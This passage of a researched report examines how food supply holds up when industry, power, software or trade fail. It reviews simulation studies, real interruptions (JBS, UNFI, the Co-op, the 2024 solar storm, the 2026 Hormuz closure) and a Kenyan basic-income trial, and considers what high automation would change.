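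The equations also have problems. They predict that rice yields would rise by over 10 percent if farmers used no pesticides, which is hard to believe and may come from mismatched data. They also tend to overestimate yields that are already very low. Where the predicted yield was higher than the present one, Moersdorf and colleagues counted no loss, so some of Africa's apparent safety may be an error. Finally, the equations compare farms that have long worked in different ways, and a farmer who has never used fertiliser knows how to manage without it, unlike one who suddenly runs out.

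### Getting food to people in a blackout

*Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) presents a system-dynamics model that links food supply to the power grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transport and the workforce. This type of model follows stocks and flows over time, so a shortage in one place can cause shortages elsewhere.

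The links between supplies matter because a mill can produce flour only until the first of its essential stocks runs out. A mill with ten days' worth of grain but only three days' worth of diesel for its generator would stop after three days without a fuel delivery. The fuel depot may have plenty of diesel but no electricity to pump it. Even if the depot has a generator, its staff may have no petrol to drive to work.

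Blouin and colleagues tested their model against the Venezuelan blackouts of 2019. The power failed in every state on the afternoon of 7 March, and many areas were still without it at noon on 10 March, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Nationwide Blackout in Venezuela* (2019). The government blamed sabotage. Mongabay's *Days of darkness* (2019) reports that satellites had detected fires the day before at a substation that connects three hydroelectric plants to the rest of the country. Other observers blamed poor maintenance, and Chatham House estimates that less than a third of Venezuela's installed generating capacity was working in 2019.

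Other services soon failed too. CSIS's *Venezuela's Man-Made Power Outage* describes closed petrol stations, lost phone and internet connections, and widespread looting, including of food shops. At least 21 people had died by the time it was published. Inflation had made banknotes scarce, so while card machines were down, many people with money in the bank couldn't buy food unless the shopkeeper gave them credit. Recovery was incomplete. The authorities rationed power in 20 states, and another blackout hit 14 states a year later.

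The model's main results are for the United States. If a cyberattack severely damaged the grid and repairs took weeks or months, people would eat much less, but there would probably be enough calories for everyone if they shared the food fairly. If an electromagnetic pulse hit most of the mainland and recovery took a year, there could be a famine. Food stocks probably explain much of the difference, because a country can live on stored grain for a few months if it can mill and move it, but a year-long outage would also damage the next harvest.

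Venezuela is a useful but limited test. Its blackouts were much shorter than a year, and it was already poor and short of food, so a model could match what happened there and still be wrong about America in the eighth month of an outage. The condition that food be shared fairly would also be hard to meet, because someone would have to decide who gets the food and deliver it with little fuel and few working telephones.

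Many people could lose much of their food even without a power failure. *Propagation of disruptions in supply networks of essential goods* (2022) simulates the loss of a single supermarket distribution centre in a country's supply network. Supply falls below a critical level of 66 percent of normal for about 20 percent of the population, although the country as a whole loses only around 10 percent. The losses are concentrated because a supermarket chain often supplies a whole region from one centre. The simulation covers the immediate loss rather than a famine, and people might drive to another district or another chain. But it gives a better idea of what could happen if one company's ordering software failed than simulations of national blackouts do.

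### Grain trade after a loss of industry

Importing countries would be exposed even if their own farms did fairly well. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) applies Moersdorf and colleagues' yield losses to 2022 world trade in the same four crops. It assumes that each country's exports fall by the same percentage as its yields and that no country finds new trading partners.

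Most countries lose between a quarter and a half of their imports. Wheat imports usually fall by 20 to 30 percent, although some African and European countries lose 40 to 60 percent. Russia becomes slightly more important than the United States and Canada as a wheat exporter because its farms use less fertiliser, so their output falls less without it.

Jehn and colleagues compared a loss of industry with a nuclear war between India and Pakistan that put 37 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. In the war scenario, the typical loss of wheat yield is similar, but most countries lose between half and all of their food imports. The cold caused by the soot would affect the big northern exporters most, whereas a loss of industry would affect nearly all exporters to a similar degree.

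The assumption that exports fall in proportion to harvests is optimistic for importers. Suppose a country harvests 100 tonnes of wheat, eats 70 and exports 30. If its harvest falls by 40 percent to 60 tonnes, the model assumes it exports 18 and keeps 42. A government whose people normally eat 70 would be more likely to ban exports, and importers would then lose all 30 tonnes. Jehn and colleagues expect many countries to do this and describe their results as the minimum change. They also leave out the loss of transport and machinery, which they think could make a loss of industry worse than the nuclear war.

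### Farming by hand

*Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) concludes that people could feed everyone without electricity. It assumes that yields fall by 60 percent, roughly to their level before industrial farming. In this scenario, people stop feeding crops to animals or turning them into fuel, and halve the waste after harvest. Beans, peas, and human and animal waste supply nitrogen, while ash from old wood in landfills supplies potassium. There would be enough food to meet 115 percent of the world's needs.

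| Continent | Calories per person per day without industry | Months of stored food | People who would have to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 5,500 | 9.7 | 400 million in |
| South America | 3,300 | 5.0 | None |
| Europe | 1,300 | 6.9 | 280 million out |
| Asia | 2,200 | 3.4 | None |
| Oceania | 7,400 | 13.2 | 40 million in |
| Africa | 1,800 | 1.7 | 160 million out |
| World | 2,400 | 4.1 | 440 million |

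Moving people to the grain may take less shipping than moving grain to them, because an adult eats over 200 kilograms of grain a year but has to make the voyage only once. North America and Oceania might also need more farm workers. Cole and colleagues rely on a companion study, Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues' *Non-food needs if industry is disabled* (2016), for the claim that wind-powered ships could carry everyone. If each ship took 500 people, moving 440 million would take 880,000 voyages. A typical voyage of 12,000 kilometres at 10 kilometres an hour would take 50 days, about as long as Africa's stored food would last. Cole and colleagues would send the ships back full of grain to gain time, and they think other sources of food would probably make moving people between continents unnecessary.

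The figure for Europe may be much too low. Cole and colleagues assume that European yields would fall by about 86 percent, while Moersdorf and colleagues estimate an average loss there of about 44 percent. With the smaller loss, Europe would have roughly 5,000 calories per person a day and nobody would have to leave. The two studies nearly agree about Africa, with losses of about 23 and 26 percent, so its shortage is harder to dismiss. African farms depend least on industry, but even a small loss is dangerous for people who have little food to begin with.

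Labour is a problem everywhere. Cole and colleagues acknowledge that most of the people who would have to farm by hand don't know how and aren't used to physical work. They expect this problem to be short-lived and stored food to cover it. But they estimate that the world has about four months' worth of stored food, and a blackout that began just after planting could leave a northern country waiting a year or more for its first crop sown by hand.

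There would be plenty of cattle to pull ploughs. The world has about 1.4 billion, or one for every 1.2 hectares of cultivated land, while farmers before industrialisation typically managed with one animal for every 7.4 hectares. But few of today's cattle have pulled a plough. At one animal for every 5 hectares, farmers would need to train about 345 million, and if the animals worked in pairs, people would have to make around 170 million ploughs. Cole and colleagues suggest using wood or iron from landfills. Cities would have to get their ploughs from elsewhere, though a village with a good carpenter might make enough for itself.

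In Moersdorf and colleagues' scenario, stored diesel keeps tractors working for the first year, which gives farmers time to build tools and train animals. Cole and colleagues assume a worse case, in which no electrical machine works from the first day. People could then have only a few weeks to prepare instead of a year.

Fair sharing may be the least realistic assumption. The world average of 2,400 calories a day is only 15 percent more than people need. If a third of people ate 3,100, the rest would average about 2,050, slightly less than they need. Cole and colleagues deliberately leave out economics and politics, so their study shows that feeding everyone is physically possible, but not how it would happen. In Sen's terms, an office worker in a blackout has little entitlement to the food a farmer has grown, because the worker has no wage, land or working bank card.

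### Resilient foods

Resilient foods are foods that people could produce in large amounts when ordinary farming fails. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research organisation, has studied many of them, including seaweed, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas or hydrogen. Many of these foods suit a disaster that blocks sunlight but leaves factories standing. They would be little use if industry stopped. Growing the bacteria, for example, requires pumps, coolant and electricity.

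The simpler options include seaweed and protein pressed from leaves, which a village could make. *Feeding Everyone if the Sun is Obscured and Industry is Disabled* (Denkenberger, Cole and colleagues, 2017) considers ten years with little sunlight and no industry, and concludes that such foods could still feed humanity. According to *2021 ALLFED Highlights*, a suitable mixture of resilient foods needn't cause any life-threatening deficiency, although it might provide too little vitamin D, E or K. This depends on preparation and an effective response.

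Other researchers have studied ways to keep a little electricity. A study in *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights* examines whether people could modify cars to run on gas from heated wood and use them as generators. A few such cars could power a clinic or a radio station, though they could not replace a fertiliser plant. People could then learn from the radio how to make ploughs or which leaves are safe to eat.

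These plans depend on instructions and equipment being in place before the power fails. A household that first hears about leaf protein during a famine has to find the right leaves, learn the method and avoid poisoning itself, perhaps without the internet. Cole and colleagues recommend spreading the information beforehand, which would cost far less than storing years of food.

Much of this research comes from a small group. David Denkenberger co-authored the studies of harvests, blackouts, trade and farming by hand. The trade study takes its yields from the harvest study, so any mistake in those yields affects both. Some of the group's conclusions are bleak, including that a year-long power outage in the United States could cause famine, but its more hopeful ones have had little independent checking.

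### Losing the software while the power stays on

An automated economy would still need the inputs that these simulations remove, such as nitrogen fertilizer for wheat and electricity for mills. If a highly automated country lost power for a year, its losses would probably be at least as large as those in the simulations.

The losses could also come sooner. The first-year results depend on farmers using up their stored diesel, but a tractor that has no cab and depends on a remote server may be useless even with a full tank. A country that relies on such tractors could go almost directly to the losses that Moersdorf and colleagues expect once stocks are gone. For soybeans, the yield loss would be 42 percent instead of 15 percent.

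Africa's relative safety could also disappear. Its farms do well in the simulation because many now use few industrial inputs. If automation spread to African smallholdings and their owners gave up their hoes and seed stores, a vulnerability map based on 2010 yields would be badly out of date.

In a software failure, unlike a blackout, refrigerators, water pumps and telephones might keep working, which would make repairs much easier. But a backup generator would not help a mill whose control program had stopped. The length of the interruption would depend on whether engineers had a clean copy of the program and whether staff could run the mill without it. None of these simulations includes that information.

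The models are even less able to represent machines that keep working but make bad decisions. In Moersdorf and colleagues' equation for wheat, yield always rises with nitrogen. If faulty software spread three times the right amount, the equation would predict a better harvest, while a real field might have flattened stalks and polluted drainage. A farmer would also notice a blackout within seconds, but might not notice a bad fertiliser program until the crop was nearly ripe.

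All the remedies require people who can take over the farming. Suppose a country without industry needs a third of its people to farm by hand. If 3 percent of them farm now, each farmer has about ten others to teach. If automation had reduced that share to 0.3 percent, each would have about 110 to teach, and many of these teachers would only ever have supervised machines. Retired farmers could help for a generation. After that, the country would need to pay people to practise, perhaps on a few working farms with animals and simple tools.

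Automation would reduce some of the risks in the simulations. A pandemic couldn't shut down a grid that needed no staff, and the workforce would matter less in a model like Blouin and colleagues'. Faster repairs would matter most for large power transformers, which are often custom-made and take 12 to 24 months to build. That delay is one reason an outage could last so long, but automated factories that still had power might build replacements in weeks.

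## Records of real interruptions to food supply

Records of real failures include how people responded, which modellers have to assume in a simulation. In 2021 and 2025, criminals disabled the computers of a meatpacker, a food wholesaler and a supermarket chain while the power stayed on. In 2024, a solar storm disturbed the satellite signals that tractors use for steering. In 2026, war closed the Strait of Hormuz, which cut food deliveries to the Gulf within days and fertiliser deliveries to much of the world for months.

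### The attack on JBS

On Sunday 30 May 2021, the criminal group REvil attacked the meatpacker JBS with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The group got in through an old administrator account that nobody had deactivated and only a weak password protected, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Supplemental Memo on Committee’s Investigation into Ransomware* (2021). JBS shut down its systems to contain the attack, and its plants closed. Executives organised the response through personal email accounts and text messages.

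Phones and computers were down when workers arrived at JBS meatworks in Australia on Monday morning. A union official expected thousands of members to go without pay, according to The New Daily's *Cyber attack shuts down JBS meatworks across Australia, US, Canada* (2021). ITPro's *Cyber attack shuts down food giant JBS* quotes Australia's agriculture minister as saying that JBS's technology "goes to the heart of the quality assurance of the beef". Without it, a plant could presumably still cut up a carcass, but it might not be able to prove to a foreign buyer that the meat had passed inspection.

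Monday was a public holiday in the United States, so the effect there appeared on Tuesday. Ohio State University's *JBS Cyber Attack and Cattle Slaughter Update* reports that American plants slaughtered 27,000 fewer cattle that day than a week earlier, or 22 percent. That is close to JBS's share of American meat processing, about a fifth, so most of its beef plants there were probably idle while its rivals kept operating. Slaughter was down 13 percent on Wednesday and back to normal on Thursday.

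JBS USA announced that it had lost less than one day's production, but the national figures suggest a larger loss of American beef. The shortfalls on Tuesday and Wednesday totaled about 43,000 cattle, which is nearly two days' worth if JBS normally slaughters a fifth of the country's cattle, or about 24,000 a day. Both estimates could be right, because the company's figure covers every country and every kind of meat.

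Plants made up some of the loss by slaughtering 98,000 cattle on Saturday 5 June, one of the highest Saturday totals in years, according to Western Livestock Journal's *Processing utilization still badly needed*. Farmers had to keep feeding animals that were ready for slaughter, but Country Guide's *U.S. livestock* shows that wholesale prices for choice beef rose by only about 1 percent on Tuesday.

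JBS recovered quickly because the attackers hadn't infected its backup servers. Most of its plants were already running again when it paid an $11 million ransom to protect its data and avoid further trouble. The case is good evidence for keeping backups, but it isn't much of a test of working by hand, because JBS restored its computers before anyone had to run a plant for long without them.

### Two weeks by hand

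The American wholesaler United Natural Foods (UNFI) supplies 30,000 locations in North America, including Whole Foods shops. According to The Packer's *Whole Foods Supplier United Natural Foods Says Cyber Incident Disrupted Operations*, it noticed intruders in its network on 5 June 2025 and took its systems offline. A week later it was shipping from the vast majority of its distribution centres (UNFI, 2025), but staff were still using manual workarounds. Electronic ordering returned by 16 June and the other core systems by 26 June.

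During the outage, warehouse staff picked and shipped orders with whatever systems still worked, and many worked overtime. Shops tracked deliveries with pen and paper, according to local news outlets cited by The Record. In UNFI's *United Natural Foods, Inc. Special Call* (2025), executives estimated the pre-tax loss at $65 million to $75 million. Lost sales accounted for $40 million to $50 million of that. Manual work, overtime and spoiled food cost about $20 million, and outside experts about $5 million.

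UNFI estimated that it lost $350 million to $400 million in sales. It normally sells about $87 million a day, so this was between four and five days' sales. If all of the loss fell in the twenty days before its core systems returned, it still sold nearly four-fifths of its usual amount over that period. The first few days were probably much worse than this average. Cybersecurity Dive reports from the company's later results that the attack took about 5 percent off the quarter's sales growth, which is consistent with UNFI's estimate.

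The cyberattack on the Co-op, a member-owned British supermarket chain, began on 25 April 2025, when somebody impersonated an employee, answered the security questions and got that employee's account reset. Rob Elsey, the Co-op's head of technology, describes what followed in the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Security software flagged the account within minutes, and staff spent the weekend locking the intruders out. The following Thursday, a program inside the network tried to contact a criminal website, which is how attackers typically fetch ransomware. The Co-op then cut all communication within that part of its network and rebuilt about 40 key machines.

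The Co-op kept every shop open, but for about two weeks it ordered their food through emergency procedures. Its depots went back to manual processes, which were much less efficient. When the committee's chair asked whether the paper systems had been ready, the Co-op's general counsel, Dominic Kendal-Ward, answered that they existed, "but it is about how often you test them".

The Co-op gave priority to "lifeline" shops in places such as the Scottish Highlands and islands, where customers have no other shop nearby. Its wholesale business had separate systems that the attack didn't affect. According to Co-op's *Half-year Report* (2025), that business delivered about 350,000 cases of food to 209 shops belonging to independent co-operative societies, or roughly 1,700 cases each.

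Accounts differ on whether customers could pay. Elsey told MPs that the payment systems were isolated from the rest of the network and kept working, while the BBC's *Co-op says cyber-attack cost it £206m in lost sales* mentions payment problems. Trouble at individual shops might explain the difference.

Co-op (2026) estimates that the attack reduced its revenue for the year by £285 million and its profit by £107 million. Some of this loss came after the computers were working again, because customers had got used to shopping elsewhere. Lost sales overstate how much food people went without, because someone who finds no bread at the Co-op usually buys it from a competitor. A lost sale is more likely to mean a missed meal on an island with only one shop.

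### A solar storm at planting time

The strongest geomagnetic storm in about two decades began on 10 May 2024, when many farmers in the American Midwest were planting maize with tractors that steer by satellite. A tractor's receiver calculates its position from the time satellite signals take to arrive, and a nearby base station at a known location broadcasts corrections that make the position accurate to a few centimetres. The corrections work because the upper atmosphere normally delays the signals to the tractor and the base station by almost the same amount. During the storm, the delay varied greatly over short distances, so the corrections were wrong.

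Some farmers stopped planting, and others steered by hand. Crooked rows were one problem. Another was inaccurate records of the planter's path, which sprayers and other equipment follow later in the season. If the saved path was half a metre out, a sprayer following it in June would flatten the maize.

The signals recovered within a couple of days, and American maize yields set a record that year. Forecasters had given about a day's warning. A farmer with only three dry days left in a wet spring, or with a tractor that could not be steered by hand, would have lost much more.

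### Whether shops can sell food that a computer doesn't recognise

Mohammed Alzuhair, a doctoral student at Durham University's business school, argued in February 2026 that modern food supply depends on digital approval. If a system can't confirm a shipment, nobody can release, insure, sell or legally distribute the food, so a full warehouse can be useless. Alzuhair describes a stress test in which loaded lorries wait because their release codes have failed. Within days, the stock records no longer match the shelves. After about 72 hours people have to step in, but companies have often abolished their paper procedures, and nobody has trained the staff to use them.

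Alzuhair's example of JBS fits the beginning of the argument well, because the plants stopped even though the animals, workers and buildings were all there. But they stopped because JBS had shut down its computers as a precaution, and they restarted once the computers did. Alzuhair also notes that some Australian farmers overrode the systems.

The UNFI and Co-op cases are harder to reconcile with the claim that unrecognised food becomes unusable. Both companies moved large amounts of food without their normal systems for well over 72 hours. People decided what to send, wrote it down and sorted out the invoices afterwards. UNFI was still catching up on delayed invoices and payments in July. Both companies worked more slowly and made more mistakes, and some food spoiled or went to the wrong shops as a result.

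The argument about training holds up better. The Co-op had paper procedures, but Kendal-Ward stressed that their value depends on how often a company tests them, and in its filing the Co-op blamed manual processing for limiting how much it could deliver. A company that had discarded its paper procedures might have delivered far less. None of these companies had discarded theirs, so Alzuhair's worst case remains untested.

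Food law also matters more for some foods than for others. A shopkeeper can sell potatoes with a handwritten price, but selling beef without inspection records, or a ready meal without a list of allergens, could make somebody ill. In a long outage a government could relax some of these rules, but it would have to decide quickly which ones were safe to drop.

### Food in the Gulf after the strait closed

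The Gulf states import most of their food because they have little rain or farmland. According to Agroberichten Buitenland, the Dutch agriculture ministry's foreign news service, over 70 percent of these imports normally come through the Strait of Hormuz, a passage about 33 kilometres wide between Iran and Oman. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran closed the strait to most commercial ships the next day. Traffic fell by more than 80 percent within days. Insurers withdrew their cover for the region, which would have kept away even many shipowners who were willing to risk the missiles.

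| Country | Staple foods in reserve | Main ways around the strait | Reported price changes in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 2 to 4 months | Its own Red Sea ports | No figure reported |
| United Arab Emirates | 4 to 6 months | East-coast ports, rail, air freight | No figure reported |
| Qatar | Silos that can hold 2 years of rice, oil and sugar | Lorries through Saudi Arabia, air freight | Perishables up 10 to 20% |
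| Kuwait | 3 to 4 months | Lorries through Saudi Arabia, some air freight | Meat and fish up more than 30%, basic foods frozen |
| Bahrain | 3 to 4 months | Lorries through Saudi Arabia, some air freight | Fresh meat and fish up 30 to 100% |

The figure for Qatar is the capacity of its silos, which may not have been full. All the reserves consist mainly of foods that keep, such as rice, wheat, sugar and cooking oil. In Saudi Arabia, fresh produce lasts two weeks at most.

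As with the grain stocks discussed earlier, a reserve lasts longer if some imports still arrive. If a country imported 90 percent of its food, all through the strait, a reserve of three and a half months' food would last a little under four months with no other route, and nearly eight if lorries and planes replaced half of the lost imports. Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar are closest to this case because all their ports are inside the strait.

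Rerouting was slow and expensive. Ships that went to the Saudi port of Jeddah took 10 to 14 days longer, and lorries then had to carry the food about 1,200 kilometres across the desert. Shipping lines added surcharges of $800 to $4,500 per container. Iran also attacked four of the alternative ports outside the strait, Fujairah and Khor Fakkan in the United Arab Emirates and Duqm and Salalah in Oman.

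Planes carried much of the fresh food. The supermarket chain Lulu said 37 chartered flights brought in more than 6,000 tonnes, according to Dawn's *Strait of Hormuz blockage drives up Gulf food bills* (2026). That is about 160 tonnes per flight, more than an ordinary large cargo plane can lift, so the total probably includes other shipments. Air freight kept fruit and fish in the shops, but 6,000 tonnes is only about 100 grams for each of the Gulf states' roughly 60 million people, far too little to feed them.

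Nearly five weeks into the war, Ghanem, in *How years of planning allow Gulf food security systems to face Iran*, found supermarkets across the region largely stocked, with modest price rises and occasional gaps. A café in Doha had run out of avocados. In mid-March, a father of four in Bahrain told reporters that there was no shortage, although the price of meat had almost doubled.

After the food price crisis of 2008, governments prepared for an interruption to supply by building silos, signing up suppliers in more countries and buying farmland abroad. Qatar spent heavily on stores and dairy farms after its neighbours began blockading it in 2017. When the strait closed, Kuwait froze the prices of basic foods, subsidised imported meat and banned food exports. Bahrain sent out inspectors, who closed at least one shop for raising prices without good reason.

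The timing was lucky too. The war began during Ramadan, when food sales usually peak, so shops had already stocked up. It was also the end of winter, so Gulf farmers could still harvest vegetables outdoors for a few more weeks.

These accounts cover only the first five weeks, when food reserves were still plentiful. One analyst told Ghanem that the reserves would start to run low after three months. The accounts also describe supermarket customers better than they describe the Gulf's many low-paid migrant workers, who would find it much harder to pay double for meat.

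### From fertiliser to harvest

The closure also stopped fertiliser exports, which threatens the food supply even of people who eat nothing shipped through the strait. Before the war, the strait carried about a third of the world's traded urea, the most widely used nitrogen fertiliser, and nearly half of seaborne sulphur, which factories need to make phosphate fertiliser. Urea from the Middle East cost over $590 a tonne on 5 March, about $90 more than a week earlier, according to Food Security Portal's *The Iran war*.

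A missing fertilizer cargo takes months to affect anyone's meals. A shipload of urea that should have left Qatar in April might have reached an Indian port in May and a rice field in July. The farmer would harvest the rice in November, and people would eat it over the following year. Until November, they eat rice from earlier harvests, so shops look normal.

Crops need most of their nitrogen while they are growing fastest, so urea that arrives two months late is no use to that crop. Soil holds phosphate much better than nitrogen, so a field fertilised well for years can often go a season without more phosphate. IFDC's *How the Strait of Hormuz Crisis Is Threatening Global Food Security* (2026) adds that stocks of fertiliser are generally smaller than stocks of oil. By the time food prices rise sharply, it is too late to protect the harvest.

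EconoTimes' *Hormuz Fertilizer Disruptions Raise 2027 Food Supply Risks* (2026) reports that FAO's October forecast for the 2026 cereal harvest was 2,979 million tonnes, 2.1 percent less than in 2025 but still the second largest on record. Many northern farmers had bought their spring fertiliser before the war began, so this harvest is a poor test of how the closure will affect food supply.

The UN's trade agency estimates that about 16 million tonnes of fertiliser normally pass through the strait, presumably in a year. If all of it were urea, which is 46 percent nitrogen, it would contain about 7 million tonnes of nitrogen. The world's farmers use roughly 110 million tonnes of nitrogen a year, so as a rough upper limit, losing all of these shipments for a year would cut their supply by about 7 percent. Yields would fall by less, because the last kilogram of fertiliser on a field adds the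 least. The estimate leaves out factories elsewhere that normally make fertiliser from the Gulf's natural gas, some of which have also shut.

The world has grain in store and could manage a loss of a few percent if everybody shared it. But farmers won't share it equally, because those in rich countries can pay more for the remaining fertiliser, while a smallholder in Africa or South Asia may have to go without. Governments could make this worse by banning grain exports, as several did in 2008 and 2022.

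The United Nations set up a task force in March to get fertiliser through the Strait of Hormuz, but its plan needs the agreement of both the United States and Iran. *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis* (Wongcha-um and Ghoshal, 2026) reports that the plan was still not in use on 14 October. The official in charge, Jorge Moreira da Silva, said it could start within 7 to 10 days of a deal. Without a deal in the following few weeks, farmers would miss the planting season, and parts of Asia and Africa could face a food crisis. Fertiliser exports from the Gulf were still largely halted in September, more than six months after the war began.

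Some people are already eating less well because of the war. The World Food Programme warned that poor families were having to choose between meals, medicine and schooling, and that expensive fuel had raised the cost of delivering aid to them. FAO's food price index in September was 5.8 percent higher than a year earlier. That rise is serious for a family that spends two-thirds of its income on food, though modest for one that spends a tenth.

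Researchers may never know exactly how much hunger the closure caused. American forecasters put the chance of a historically strong El Niño in the last three months of 2026 at 83 percent. El Niño is a warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall in many farming regions. If harvests are poor in 2027, researchers will have to separate the effects of the weather from those of fertiliser shortages and expensive diesel.

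### Why most people kept eating

| Interruption | Warning | Stocks | Substitutes | Manual fallback | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JBS | None | Meat in shops and cold stores | Other meatpackers | Hardly tried | JBS, farmers, workers sent home |
| UNFI | About a day | Food in shops and depots | Other wholesalers, for some shops | Paper records, overtime | UNFI and its insurers |
| Co-op | Six days | Food in shops and depots | Rival shops, its own wholesale network | Paper procedures in depots | Co-op |
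| Solar storm | About a day | Not needed | Waiting a day or two | Steering by hand | Farmers |
| Hormuz, food | Years to prepare, almost none on the day | Months of staples, days of fresh food | Other ports, lorries, planes | Not needed | Governments, retailers, shoppers |
| Hormuz, fertiliser | Months before harvests fall | Small | Other exporters, at a higher price | Manure, beans | Farmers, then the poorest shoppers |

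Alternative suppliers seem to have mattered most in the cyberattacks. JBS's rivals kept slaughtering cattle, and most Co-op customers could walk to another supermarket. In the Gulf, stocks mattered more because the closure affected every importer at once. The stocks gave governments and retailers time to arrange deliveries by lorry and plane, and together the stocks and deliveries kept the shelves full.

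Fertiliser is the most worrying case, although the shortage came with the longest warning. Farmers have known about it since March, but that doesn't help those who can't afford the higher price, and the governments that could reopen the route have other priorities.

Money also made a large difference in the Gulf. Kuwait could afford to subsidise meat, and Lulu could afford to charter planes without immediately passing on the cost. But the strait carries the Gulf's oil exports as well as its food imports, so its closure also reduced the income of the governments paying for the emergency, and they relied on savings to get through the first weeks.

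### What high automation would change

High automation would weaken the manual fallback most. Suppose 200 people in a depot normally pick 100,000 cases of food a day. If the ordering software fails and they work at four-fifths of their usual speed, they can still send out 80,000. At the same rate per person, 20 staff in an automated depot could send out 8,000. They might not manage even that, because a robotic warehouse like Ocado's may have no aisles for people to reach the food.

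It might also be harder for automated plants to catch up after a failure. American meatpackers recovered some of their lost production by working an unusually busy Saturday. An automated plant needs no overtime pay, so it could easily run an extra shift, but a plant that already ran 24 hours a day, seven days a week would have no time for one.

Automation could weaken or strengthen substitute suppliers, depending on how far it exposed competing companies to failures with a common cause. The attack on JBS left other meatpackers unharmed because they had their own computers. The Co-op's wholesale network was useful because it also had separate systems, which an efficiency drive might well have merged.

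Automation could improve warning and repair. The Co-op's security software detected the stolen account within minutes, much faster than a person reading logs would have. Software can also compare thousands of routes when a port closes, and driverless lorries could have crossed Saudi Arabia without stopping for rest. But they would have needed the same roads and refrigerated trailers, and insurers would still have been unwilling to cover a ship that Iran might attack, even with better software.

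Sensors that direct fertiliser only to the parts of a field that need it would make a scarce supply cover more land. They would help most on large farms that can afford them, but the farmers most at risk from the closure spread urea by hand.

Automation could also make people more likely to lose their food and income at the same time. In the cyberattacks, nearly all the affected customers still had wages because their employers didn't use JBS's or the Co-op's computers. A highly automated country might pay its citizens from taxes on machines. A failure that stopped the machines would then reduce the money for these payments just as food became scarce, as the closure of Hormuz cut Gulf governments' oil income and food imports at once.

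### Failures that left no record

All of these failures were partial. JBS processes a fifth of American meat, and the rest of the industry could help. The Co-op's computers failed while the power, roads, telephones and rival supermarkets still worked. Every company also had thousands of employees who knew roughly how to do the job without a computer. None of the cases shows how an almost fully automated company would cope, or what would happen if every supermarket in a country lost its ordering software in the same week.

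Much of the evidence also comes from the companies themselves, which had reason to reassure customers and investors. JBS, for example, claimed to have lost less than a day's production. UNFI's figures are probably more reliable, because investors can sue a listed company that misleads them.

Some failures never become public. A cyberattack in April 2025 stopped the British retailer Marks & Spencer's online sales for nearly seven weeks. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told MPs that the company had reason to believe two other large British firms had been hit by major attacks in the previous four months and hadn't reported them, according to Claims Journal's *UK Companies Should Have to Disclose Major Cyberattacks, M&S Says* (2025). Norman didn't say whether either firm sold food.

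Small failures are even harder to count. If a bakery's ordering system crashes and the manager phones the mill, the bakery still gets its flour and nobody writes a report. The public record therefore makes failures look rarer, and typically more serious, than they are. It also leaves out most of the cases in which a manual fallback worked, which a highly automated food company would most need to study before removing the staff who can step in.

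## Trials and interruptions of food bought with transfers

During the cyberattacks on food companies, customers still had money and could usually shop elsewhere. People who live on transfers can be unable to buy food from a fully stocked shop because their benefit card is empty. Far more people would face this risk if machines did most paid work. Trials and interruptions of transfers already provide evidence on how reliably people eat when someone else supplies their food money. Researchers have given cash to thousands of people and compared their diets with those of similar people who got none. In November 2025, a budget dispute delayed the food benefits that about 42 million Americans use.

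### Twelve years of payments in Kenya

The largest trial of a basic income is in Bomet and Siaya, two poor rural counties in Kenya. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues randomly assigned 295 villages to four groups (*Universal Basic Income*, 2023). The charity GiveDirectly sends money to people's phones in three of the groups. In 44 villages, with about 5,000 residents, every adult gets $0.75 a day for 12 years, enough for basic needs such as staple food. Adults in another 80 villages got the same daily payment for two years, and those in 71 villages got about $500 at once. The remaining 100 villages got nothing, for comparison.

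After nearly two years, households in the 12-year villages consumed about 5 percent more than households in the comparison villages, and almost all the increase was food. Protein consumption rose by close to 25 percent among the people who ate the least protein and by about 15 percent among those who ate the most.

Averages can hide bad months. Before the trial, 85 percent of households had gone hungry at least once in the previous year. *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020) compared hunger at three points in time.

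| Period | Hunger in villages without payments | Effect of the payments |
|---|---|---|
| Lean season, 2019 | 39% | Less hunger |
| Late 2019 | 13% | No detectable effect |
| Lockdown and lean season, 2020 | 68% | 4.9 to 10.8 percentage points less hunger |

The payments seem to have helped most when food was hardest to get. The biggest reduction in hunger was in the villages that expected another ten years of payments, but even there about 57 percent of households reported hunger during the lockdown. Many recipients had started small businesses, and the extra income from these disappeared just as everyone else's earnings fell. J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic* concludes that the cash reduced the harm but did not fully protect anyone from it.

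The number of businesses outside farming rose by 25 percent in the 12-year villages, mostly in retail. Banerjee and colleagues found no clear rise in consumer prices, although their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. This fits Sen's view that suppliers respond to buying power. However, the new shops got much of their stock from elsewhere. A few dozen villages can buy goods from the rest of Kenya, but if everyone in the world relied on transfers, there would be no outside suppliers.

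Recipients valued their land 15 to 20 percent higher than people in the comparison villages valued theirs, although recipients hadn't acquired more of it. Some of the difference reflects better buildings, and the values are mostly guesses because few people sold land. Still, the difference suggests that landowners may capture part of a transfer that goes to everyone.

The trial also doesn't show how people would eat if transfers were all they had. At the start, 73 percent of households had a farm. Recipients moved from working for others towards working for themselves, but they worked as many hours as other people, so the payments supplemented their work rather than replacing it.

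Most of the results rely on what people told interviewers. Outside evaluators raise this in *Early findings from the world's largest UBI study*, along with the difficulty of applying the results to a whole economy. Two of the researchers are also unpaid directors of GiveDirectly. The comparison is still fairly trustworthy because the villages were chosen at random and the response rate was 97 percent. Other cash programmes have also had results in the same direction. Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis of Unconditional cash*, quotes an analysis of 115 studies of 72 programmes in low- and middle-income countries, which found that the programmes raised both food consumption and food security on average.

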